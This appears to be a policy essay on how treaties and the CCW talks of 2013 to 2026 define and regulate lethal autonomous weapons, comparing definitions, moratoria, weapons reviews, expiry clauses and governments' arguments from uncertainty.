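On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report on its last three years of work, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report includes a definition, which diplomats call a "characterization". Lundgren and Wood quote its central words, which define a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills people, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

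Hours before the Group adopted the report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the Group understood these words. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for or what it mainly does. The Group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them.

As in den Bosch reads it, the definition seems to cover the Phalanx even if a navy uses it only against missiles, because it can also attack boats and helicopters. Lundgren and Wood consider the definition far too broad for this sort of reason. They point out that a weapon built only to destroy objects is still capable of killing, for instance when debris falls on a town.

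The definition also covers the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, because its software picks the individual radar and the strike may kill the radar's crew.

The third weapon is hypothetical. A soldier tells a drone to keep enemy vehicles off a bridge until morning, and a general-purpose AI model works out where to fly, what counts as an enemy vehicle and when to attack. The definition covers this drone, although nobody designed the model as a weapon. A definition based on design might not cover it, since the model's maker could truthfully call the model a tool for writing and programming. The Group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), addressed this problem by describing a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The model, the drone and the explosive would then count as one system, even if the model ran on a computer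 far away.

Older or narrower definitions sort the same weapons differently:

| Definition | Phalanx | Harpy | Drone with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of selecting and attacking targets, with loss of life, without an operator (September 2026) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction" (Britain's former definition) | Not covered | Not covered | Arguably covered |
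| Recognises people with a camera (an imaginary rule from 2015) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if it looks for people with a camera |

Britain's former definition once seemed to describe something far off, but a drone that can interpret a spoken order arguably meets it, though the Harpy still does not. So a definition that excludes every existing weapon can suddenly start to apply to new ones.

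The word "capable" lets the 2026 definition cope with unknown technology, but it also causes problems. A general-purpose model might be able to choose targets even if an army installed it only to help a pilot navigate. Taken literally, the definition would then cover a drone whose pilot makes every decision to attack, but not an identical drone without the software, even though an engineer could install it overnight. Lundgren and Wood warn that such wording might also exempt a broken weapon until somebody repairs it, because a broken weapon is not capable of anything. They would define the weapons by what they can do "if properly functioning".

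There is also an exception for attacks in which people choose a specific group of targets. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the personnel have identified. The exception does not apply if people choose only a category of targets and the system decides what to attack within it. An order to destroy the four tanks behind a barn would presumably fall under the exception, while an order to destroy any tanks in the valley would not. But suppose a soldier tells a drone to attack the convoy that left a depot that morning, and the convoy has since split up and mixed with other traffic. The drone then has to decide which vehicles still belong to the group the soldier chose.

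No single definition is likely to do everything drafters want. Lundgren and Wood accept that nobody can foresee all future autonomous weapons. They propose a broad base definition to which drafters add terms for a particular purpose, such as whether a weapon targets people. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the American definitions rather than replace them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous.

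These proposals make a broad definition less worrying. If a treaty banned everything that met the September 2026 definition, navies would have to give up the Phalanx. But including the Phalanx would do little harm if the definition only determined which weapons the treaty covered and separate rules governed their use.

### Rules about human control

Drafters can also place requirements on people instead of machines. Many campaigners and governments want meaningful human control, a proposed standard under which a person must be able to understand, judge and stop a weapon's use of force. Drafters can write this standard into a treaty without knowing whether future weapons will fly, swim or run on a kind of computer nobody has built yet.

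But governments disagree about what control involves. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Russia told the preparatory meeting for the November review conference that human control was important, but that each state should choose its form. If an army can choose the form, it might say that giving the order put the soldier at the bridge in control.

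Limits on time and place are more definite. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours to find enemy tanks. The person who launches it may not know whether it will attack a tank in an open field or one driving through a town. The ICRC has proposed limits on how long such weapons operate, how large an area they search and how much force they use.

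A time limit does not go out of date the way a list of machines does, because an hour is the same length whatever software a weapon runs. But the limit's effect can change. A thousand drones searching for one hour do as much searching as one drone does in six weeks. As drones became cheaper, a treaty that limited time would therefore allow much larger attacks, unless it also limited how many attacks one person could start.

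Another approach is to limit the targets. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a bridge or a phone mast becomes a lawful target only when its location, its purpose or an army's use of it makes it one, and its status may change while a weapon is still searching.

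This rule works fairly well for the three weapons. It would let a navy use the Phalanx against missiles, but perhaps not against a small boat that might belong to a fisherman. It would let an air force use the Harpy against military radars, and it would let the drone at the bridge attack tanks but not soldiers on foot. The rule doesn't depend on how a weapon recognises its target, so it should still work for new kinds of software. It does less about dangers that come from speed or numbers, because two fleets of autonomous ships could comply with it and still draw their governments into a war.

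### The purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 probably has the best-known rule for technology that did not yet exist. Its drafters banned biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing diseases. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it may not keep a tonne.

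In 1973 biologists first put recombined DNA into bacteria, and in 2002 researchers built a working poliovirus from manufactured DNA. States did not need to amend the Biological Weapons Convention to cover germs made with either technique, because whether the treaty bans a germ depends on what people intend to use it for.

The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, and that wording has lasted well. But it did not stop the secret Soviet weapons programme, and the convention has no inspectors. A government can also easily misstate a laboratory's purpose, because vaccine and weapons laboratories can use much of the same equipment.

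Applying the test to weapons would raise a further problem. Biological research has peaceful purposes that an inspector can contrast with hostile ones, but an anti-missile gun and a drone that hunts people are both made for fighting, so drafters would need to separate one military purpose from another. They might ban target-selecting software except for intercepting missiles, shells and uncrewed aircraft. Such a rule would cover future ways of selecting targets, but an interceptor drone that can chase another drone can probably be made to chase a car. An owner might sincerely say the drone was for defence, then use it to attack if a war started to go badly.

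### A clause for weapons not yet invented

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to provide for future technology in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their defences against long-range missiles. Article II described these defences as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers on land.

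The negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty knew that lasers or another technology might one day replace interceptor missiles, so they added Agreed Statement D. Under it, if defences "based on other physical principles" appeared, the American and Soviet governments would discuss specific limits on them and agree on those limits as amendments to the treaty.

In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on missile defence that came to include lasers in space. Two years later his administration put forward a new reading of the treaty:

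- Article II covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972, so Article V's ban on space-based defences did not apply to lasers.
- If Article V had already covered lasers, there would have been no need for Agreed Statement D.
- The United States could therefore develop and test lasers in space. Only deploying them would require Soviet agreement.

Defenders of the older reading replied that "currently" introduced a list of examples. They held that Article V covered every kind of space-based defence, and that Agreed Statement D was needed for new devices at fixed sites on land, where the treaty allowed some defences. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the administration's reading in 1987. Congress restricted money for tests prohibited under the older reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The United States left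 the treaty in 2002.

The negotiators had written Agreed Statement D to stop countries from using new technology to evade the ABM Treaty, but it became one of the main arguments that the treaty did not cover new technology. A clause on autonomous weapons could avoid this by applying the prohibitions to every present and future technique until the parties agree otherwise. A government that wanted an exception would then have to ask for one. No wording could have stopped the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty, though.

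### Moratoria, and "not until reliable"

A moratorium is the most direct way to write "not now" into a rule. In 2013 the UN rapporteur Christof Heyns recommended that states halt at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots. The halt would last until states agreed on an international framework for them. He also asked for a panel of experts to help develop that framework.

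Heyns's condition for ending the moratorium was a political agreement, so nobody would have had to predict when the technology would be good enough. Governments that wanted the weapons would also have had to help reach that agreement to get them, whereas without a moratorium they gain from delay because they can keep building the weapons during the talks.

States did not adopt the moratorium Heyns proposed in 2013, which would have lasted until they agreed on a framework for the weapons. They still have no framework 13 years later, so the moratorium would still be in force, and governments that opposed the weapons could have prolonged it by rejecting every draft. It would also have limited what anyone could learn in the meantime, because it covered testing. Anyone who supports waiting because of what we might learn should exempt tests that put nobody in danger.

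Whaling shows how long a pause can last. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to reassess the halt by 1990. The halt is still in force, since lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. Norway objected and kept the right to hunt, and Japan left the commission in 2019. People who think whaling is wrong anyway will welcome this, but it gives governments a reason to doubt that a ban described as temporary will end.

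#### Anthropic's refusal

A moratorium can instead last until the technology meets a standard. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took this position in early 2026 in a dispute with the US Defense Department. The company prohibits the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to Varella, the department pressed Anthropic to change these terms, and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers did not exist yet.

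The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. On 11 March Varella wrote that the military was still using Claude in its war on Iran, and would reportedly continue until it had phased the model out.

Amodei's objection is to present systems, so it might not apply to better ones. It is therefore much closer to the case for a moratorium than to the view that machines should never kill people. It also relies on what engineers can observe today rather than on a forecast of what the weapons will become.

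By contrast, OpenAI's contract reportedly, by Varella's account, rules out using the company's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department can rewrite its own policy, so if it dropped a requirement for human control that no law or regulation also imposed, this limit would disappear without any change to the contract or improvement in the software.

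A company's refusal can take effect immediately, without the agreement of 128 governments. But it covers only that company's product, and the department found another supplier the same day. Varella cites five academics, including Ingvild Bode, who argue that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands.

#### What would count as reliable?

A "not until reliable" treaty would need to set a maximum error rate and a test for it. Suppose states allowed a weapon once its software mistook a civilian for a fighter less than once in 10,000 encounters. To be 95% confident of this, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a mistake. (If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no mistakes in 30,000 trials would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) A simulator or a large collection of recordings might supply that many trials.

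The result would hold only for encounters like those in the test, not for a different city, an enemy who had started wearing civilian clothes or an updated version of the software. Someone would also have to choose the figure of 1 in 10,000, and states that expect to be invaded would probably choose a higher figure than other states.

### Expiry and review dates

Drafters who do not trust their own forecasts can give the treaty an expiry date or a review date. An expiry clause ends the rule unless states renew it. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, for example, was set to last five years. A review clause keeps the rule in force and requires states to meet to discuss it.

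The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two. It took effect in 1970 for an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 states extended it indefinitely. Governments that would not have promised in 1970 to do without nuclear weapons forever could promise to do so for 25 years, and by 1995 most of them had got used to doing without them.

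An expiry date is useful if states will know more by then and will still be free to act on what they know, but it is dangerous if armies have become unwilling to give up the weapon in the meantime. Review meetings are safer but may achieve nothing. The CCW holds a review conference about every five years, and one government can block a decision there.

A fixed review date also doesn't account for how fast the technology will change. Five years may be too long to wait for software and too short for a warship. States could add other triggers for a review, such as the first confirmed attack by a swarm of more than a hundred drones. They would then have to agree that the attack had happened, which would probably be hard given the dispute over whether drones attacked autonomously in Libya.

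### Weapons reviews, and weapons that change afterwards

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is a neat answer to unforeseeable technology because it covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". In a weapons review, lawyers apply existing law to whatever engineers have made. A review can happen whenever an army buys something, whereas treaties take years.

To show how this might work, Trumbull's article describes an imaginary drone that looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives onto them. In tests it recognises 99% of armoured vehicles, but it also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. Trumbull does not conclude that the drone is illegal everywhere. An army could fly it at night, when school buses are usually empty, keep it at least 500 feet from schools and give it a smaller warhead near civilians. Its designers would first have to make these settings possible.

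A reviewer can't interpret the test results without knowing what is on the roads. If the drone comes across ten school buses for every armoured vehicle, it will mistake one bus for an armoured vehicle for each real one it finds, so about half of its targets will be buses. If there are ten armoured vehicles for every bus, only about 1% will be. A reviewer could sensibly approve the drone for a battle in open country and reject it for a town, but the approval would be worthless if commanders used it in the town anyway.

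Reviews become harder when the weapon changes, because the weapon in use is no longer quite the one the reviewer approved. It may learn while in use, or engineers may update its software every few weeks. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon which learns in use almost certainly cannot go through the testing that the law requires. Trumbull is more cautious and treats such learning as another source of uncertainty.

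Ordinary updates may be the bigger problem, because each one can look harmless. Suppose an update makes the software faster but raises its error rate by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%. Hardly anyone would order a new legal review for that. After twelve such updates, the error rate would be above 3%. Lawyers can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one they fully reviewed, rather than with the previous version.

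Conn (2025) writes that a modern weapon combines linked sensors, code and outside networks, so an error in one part may have a "domino effect" on another. Replacing a camera, for example, may change how the targeting software behaves even if nobody edits the software.

The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons required another senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings had changed substantially. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records In den Bosch explaining in Geneva on 3 September that he had used "material" throughout the draft because words like "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" seems just as open to argument. A numerical threshold would be clearer, such as requiring a new review whenever the error rate rises by a fifth, but it would catch only the errors that somebody had thought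 to measure.

Reviews also depend on a government's willingness to judge its own weapons strictly, and they are usually secret. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates in March that reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. That obligation does not cover the United States or Türkiye, which have not joined the protocol.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

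The September text is a set of agreed elements, not a treaty. It roughly follows the two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. That approach suits unforeseeable technology because any new autonomous weapon belongs to one tier or the other.

How much this achieves depends on what the prohibited tier contains. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. These restrictions would cover any future weapon, but they add little because the law already forbids armies to use such systems. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would have added much more.

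According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, in den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the Group wanted its definition to withstand the test of time. Türkiye's delegate cited another paragraph, under which the definition does not limit future understandings. States can therefore revise the definition, but a government that finds it inconvenient can also say it was always provisional.

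**Predictability.** Human Rights Watch reports that the final text contains no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In den Bosch's summary partly replaces them with a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. He had reworded this requirement for the 3 September draft because it is easier to ensure that people can understand a weapon than to ensure that they do. An army might therefore claim to comply by giving operators a manual, even if they never read it.

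This is a serious loss for anyone worried that autonomous weapons will behave unpredictably, but even a strict rule on predictability would have done little about technological change that nobody can foresee.

The text requires human judgement and control to ensure that armies comply with the law, and it sets out ways of exercising them. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read this as creating a new legal standard or requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads one paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, the drone at the bridge might be acceptable, depending on how broad a mission the soldier may authorise.

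The text provides for legal reviews and for measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Türkiye understands that each state would conduct the reviews according to its own obligations. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes calls for firmer measures at an earlier meeting, in January. Some participants wanted modifications to AI systems to lead to new training and technical support, and some objected that the draft only recommended reviews and testing. There was also concern about a provision against "significantly" modifying a weapon's mission parameters without human intervention.

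The deletions may matter more than any of this. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer refers to design and development, and that its scope narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law. The Collingridge dilemma suggests that a technology is easiest to change while it is being designed, which is the stage the text now covers least. The narrower scope also leaves out the use of these weapons outside armed conflict, by police or by a government against protesters.

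The text is not yet binding, and Jurist attributed November's failure to agree on treaty negotiations to opposition from the United States and Russia.

### Which is easier to correct, a ban or regulation?

If states adopt a full ban and the forecast behind it proves wrong because autonomous weapons spare civilians better than soldiers do, the parties could amend the treaty, though that might take years. A single government could also withdraw. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, and each withdrawal took effect six months later.

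Under the mine treaty, a country that gives notice of withdrawal but is at war when the six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. A government that discovers during an invasion that it needs the banned weapon therefore cannot legally use it in that war. It would also have to design the weapon, build it and train people to use it, which it could have done earlier if the treaty had allowed development.

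Now suppose states regulate autonomous weapons, and the weapons turn out to be much more dangerous than expected. A government could give up its own weapons, but it couldn't tighten the rules for its neighbours by itself. The countries that own the most autonomous weapons would have to agree to stricter rules, and in the CCW any one of them could block the change. If they did agree, their armies would still have to retire the weapons.

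A ban that is too strict is easier to correct than regulation that is too loose, because a government can loosen the rules for itself but needs other governments' agreement to tighten them. This also makes a ban less valuable as protection, because an aggressor can leave a treaty in six months just as Poland can, and a country that has kept its promise may find out late.

The comparison depends on how drafters write the regulation. They could put expiry dates on permissions instead of prohibitions. States might, for example, permit autonomous attacks on military radars for ten years, after which the permission would lapse unless the parties renewed it. Governments that wanted to keep the weapons would need the others' agreement. In 1899, by contrast, the ban on dropping bombs from the air had the expiry date, so governments that wanted to drop them only had to decline to renew it.

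Armies would dislike such a clause because the drones they buy may become illegal in ten years, and some governments would refuse to join because of it. Those that did join would have reason to buy fewer of the weapons and to keep training pilots, which would make the permission easier to withdraw.

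## How governments have argued from uncertainty, 2013 to 2026

Governments have spent 13 years discussing whether to write a rule on autonomous weapons. Many of them start by observing that the technology is changing fast and nobody knows where it will lead. From this, some conclude that they need a treaty now, and others that it is too early for one.

Governments raised both conclusions in Geneva on 8 September 2026, when they said what they wanted from the November review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is a machine-made transcript of what they said, partly taken from interpreters' speech, so the exact words may differ.

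### A treaty before it is too late

Austria told the meeting that rapid technological advances "leave us no more time to dwell" and that a protocol could still "prevent unintended consequences". Austria had earlier described "a race against undesirable and unpredictable consequences" of technological progress, according to Duck of Minerva. Mexico said that the law had to move as quickly as the technology. In November, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", ABC News reported.

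Pakistan has gone further than most states. In a UN debate some time after the December 2016 review conference, which it chaired, Pakistan called for a pre-emptive ban on developing and using autonomous weapons, and for an immediate moratorium by the states already developing them. It argued that artificial intelligence should not outpace the rules that govern it.

Austria's concern about unpredictable consequences is close to premise 1, that nobody can predict how the weapons will develop. The complaint that law is too slow is closer to premise 4, that control gets harder with time. It does not depend on premise 1, because slow diplomacy would be a problem even if everyone knew which weapons were coming. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also relied on premise 4 when he urged states to agree on binding rules "before it is too late" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban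 on killer robots*).

Some governments thought too many questions were still open. Norway agreed that states had not yet decided where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie, but said they should settle this during negotiations rather than before them. This is sensible because governments often don't reveal what they would accept until they are bargaining over a text that might bind them.

### Too early, or unnecessary

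The political scientist Berenike Prem collects many of the earlier statements against a treaty on autonomous weapons in a chapter of Matejova and Shesterinina's *Uncertainty in Global Politics* (2024). In April 2018 the United States said that nobody could predict "with any real certainty the true challenges and benefits" of these weapons, and that negotiating an instrument was "premature" until states shared an understanding of the risks and benefits.

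By September 2026 the United States was more specific about why it wanted more time. It wanted to work out how existing law applies to the weapons and when armies should review a weapon they have modified. It proposed a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and subgroups for particular legal and technical issues. Another of its reasons for more study was that the group had to "stay current" with rapid developments in technology. Mexico had given the same speed of change as its reason to hurry.

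Russia warned against "hasty decisions" in 2020. In 2021 it said there was no clear evidence that autonomous weapons would be too destructive ever to comply with international humanitarian law. In September 2026 it still saw no "convincing arguments" for "preventive" restrictions and said the weapons already had big advantages. The day before, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session, it had complained that some countries and campaigners were using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans.

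India said that the technologies "continue to evolve rapidly" and that rules should keep pace. It concluded that the experts needed enough time to deliberate, and that nobody should stigmatise the technology. It also pointed out that countries face different threats. Israel said little about the technology. It welcomed the experts' report but stressed that the report did not determine what kind of instrument, if any, should follow.

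Singapore used the word "premature" differently. It would like a binding treaty eventually, but said that one would hardly be effective without the states that make and operate the weapons. Better forecasts would not meet this objection. On 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the experts' work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument, an objection that doesn't depend on timing.

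Britain has partly changed its position. In 2016 it wanted the talks to avoid "speculative scenarios". In 2026 it called the experts' report "a significant milestone" and wanted a new mandate that built on it. But it also wanted to preserve consensus, and it did not join 50 states that called for treaty negotiations in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises an article in *The Guardian*.

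National interest explains some of these differences. The United States, Russia and Israel are developing the weapons and expect to benefit from them, much as France and Germany expected to benefit from aircraft when they declined to renew the balloon ban in 1907. But France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries too, and all three joined the October call for negotiations.

### How each side uses doubt

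Prem argues that uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that hinders a treaty and also something that both supporters and opponents of a ban increase or reduce for political ends. She studied public statements and campaign material and attended two meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts in 2021. Among opponents of a ban, she concentrated on the United States and Russia.

Campaigners want governments to act against a harm that has hardly happened yet, so they have few victims or statistics to point to. They try to make the future more concrete in several ways:

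- **Analogies.** They first compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers and landmines. More recently they have used face and voice recognition, which already harms people by reproducing existing inequalities. If weapons rely on similar software, they argue, the same errors will kill people.
- **Simulations.** Duck of Minerva describes tabletop exercises by UNIDIR in which government representatives considered which uses of the weapons would be a problem.
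- **Scenarios.** In 2017 campaigners showed diplomats *Slaughterbots*, a short film by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology. In the film, palm-sized drones use face recognition to find and kill politicians and activists.

*Slaughterbots* may have weakened another of the campaigners' arguments, that autonomous weapons will misidentify people. As Prem notes, the drones in the film work perfectly. A viewer could conclude that the weapons are reliable and only need to be kept away from terrorists.

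According to Prem, the leading military states have magnified the uncertainty. They have called for more research and asked for an agreed definition before any progress is made. Some have set the standard for full autonomy so high that hardly any foreseeable weapon would meet it. They also describe how better weapons might spare civilians. As long as that remains possible, they can say a ban would be a mistake.

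In Prem's evidence, campaigners and governments both play down the doubts that hurt their case and stress the ones that help it. American officials play down uncertainty when they say that testing will make the weapons behave as intended. The ICRC stresses it when it argues that some weapons are unlawful because their users cannot predict what they will hit.

### Tactical doubt and sincere doubt

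Many supporters of a treaty believe that their opponents are stalling. Daily Times quotes Pakistan's ambassador, Khalil Hashmi, accusing "a handful of states" of this. Prem writes only that the demand for a definition has delayed progress, whether or not anyone intended it to. Public statements cannot show whether the delay is deliberate, because a cautious lawyer and a diplomat trying to delay a treaty could say the same thing.

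We can learn more from what a government does once a doubt is resolved. In 2021 Russia said that further progress would be difficult without a common understanding of what autonomous weapons are. In September 2026 the experts agreed on a definition, and Russia joined the consensus. Eleven weeks later it refused to accept the word "negotiate". Russia may sincerely have wanted a definition, but the lack of one was therefore not the main obstacle. It had other objections that a definition could not answer, mainly that existing law is enough.

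A sincere doubter should also be as sceptical of convenient claims as of inconvenient ones. Russia found the case for new limits unconvincing, yet it was already sure of the weapons' advantages, for which the evidence is no better.

Campaigners do not always pass this test either. Prem's shorter article in Duck of Minerva concludes that a new norm succeeds when its supporters present the issue "as if it was certain". Her example is the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. She accepts that nobody has established whether it attacked autonomously, but says what matters is that campaigners can use the incident to show that the future has arrived. That may be good advice about persuasion, but it also gives anyone assessing the weapons' danger a reason to distrust confident claims from both sides.

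The American case is harder to judge. The United States named the topics it wanted to study and suggested that governments share information about how they apply the law, as we would expect of a government that wanted to learn. But one of those topics was the review of modified weapons, and Ireland said that an earlier draft had included such reviews but the final text did not. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) accuses both governments of weakening the September text. If American delegates opposed the provision on modified weapons, they helped to keep open a question that they then cited as a reason for more talks. They might still have acted in good faith if they thought the provision was badly written.

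Asking a doubtful government in advance what would change its mind would reveal more. The United States could say, for example, that it would accept binding rules if tests showed that the weapons often mistake civilians for fighters. It set no such condition in its September statement. Treaty supporters could likewise say what evidence would persuade them to permit more of the weapons.

Whether a government keeps building the weapons is a less useful test of whether it doubts their safety. A government with doubts might stop, but it might also continue for fear that a rival would.

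Even proof of bad faith would not show that the doubt was wrong. A government can stall by pointing out something true.

### From "discuss" to "elaborate"

The mandates states have given their experts show how slowly the talks have moved. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives the 2013 mandate, United Nations (2022) gives the 2021 mandate, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) gives the 2023 mandate.

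| Year | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2023 mandate gave the Group three years for the first time, according to the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. States asked it to finish preferably before the end of 2025. They also told it not to prejudge the nature of the instrument, so it could write provisions without states agreeing that they would become law. The Group held 30 days of formal meetings over the three years, plus informal consultations.

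On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution asked the CCW's members to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", but it did not call for a treaty now. Stop Killer Robots called it extremely disappointing that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations urgently (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

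At the start of the Group's March 2026 session, more than 40 states supported negotiations based on its draft text. By the end of the week more than 70 did, including a group of African states, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 66 parties to the CCW among them, just over half of the 128. The campaign also counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument in general, which is a weaker commitment than supporting negotiations based on the draft text.

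**The experts' report.** The Group officially adopted its report on Friday, 4 September 2026, but French and American delegates later said that it reached agreement early on Saturday. The chair had proposed stopping the clock on Friday evening, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, what the Group should do next.

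On 22 October the 50 states, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny.

#### The review conference

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute about the rights of observers, such as campaign groups, disrupted the opening of the conference on 16 November. Russia had already objected in September to observers making "politicized" accusations against governments.

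Løvold gives the most detailed account of what followed. He works for Lex International, an organisation that wants a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. ABC News and Jurist confirm the outcome, but his account of who objected to which words is partly second-hand:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
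2. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", from the 2023 mandate.
3. On Friday afternoon the draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was down to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised that the instrument would be binding.
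5. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Delegates said the Russian negotiators claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms. The experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

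The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" was a political defeat for supporters of a treaty, but the word "elaborate" does not rule one out. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, at Russia's suggestion, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024. But the experts on autonomous weapons, unlike that committee, do not know whether they are writing a treaty.

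The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". It does go further than the earlier mandates, because the experts may now write a whole instrument instead of a list of elements. But states lost a year and any assurance of binding rules compared with the October proposal.

### Why delay wins under consensus

In the CCW, a proposal fails if even one state objects. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments follow their allies, so the real chance might be higher, but it is zero if any state is determined to object.

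Uncertainty favours whatever happens when the parties fail to agree. In Geneva, that means armies can go on developing and using autonomous weapons under the general law. A government that wants this outcome only has to remain unconvinced that the weapons need a treaty, without having to convince anyone that they are safe.

This also limits how far governments can use the option-value argument to defend two more years of talks. The argument applies to a government that refuses permission while it learns, but the governments in Geneva are waiting for a text while armies remain free to deploy the weapons. To defend waiting on those terms, they would need to show that they could still withdraw the weapons in 2028 if they learned something bad about them.

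For an army that already wants to use autonomous weapons, failing to ban them differs little from permitting them. Some would object that the two are not the same, because international humanitarian law still applies, any government can set stricter limits for its own forces, and no state has formally approved the weapons by agreeing to more talks. That distinction may matter to lawyers in a later dispute.

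There is a good argument for consensus, though, because a rule that Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States had all accepted would restrain the main producers. The United States said that the CCW brings together "all of the key countries", and South Korea and South Africa warned against splitting the work between forums. China said that it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. The blinding laser protocol shows that the CCW can produce an early ban when the major powers want one.

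The drawback of keeping the major powers in the talks is that they can prolong the talks for the other states. Panama had such doubts about more discussion without a negotiating mandate that it proposed limiting the Group's meetings to five days.

### What other forums could do

Supporters of a treaty can start the process within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing. According to Stop Killer Robots, if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all countries. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate by August would be just enough, if all of them also agreed to use this procedure.

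Article 8 lets a majority start negotiations, but it does not clearly let a majority adopt the resulting protocol. The conference must adopt a protocol in the same way that states adopted the convention itself in 1980, which was without a vote. Opponents could therefore argue that the protocol also needs consensus.

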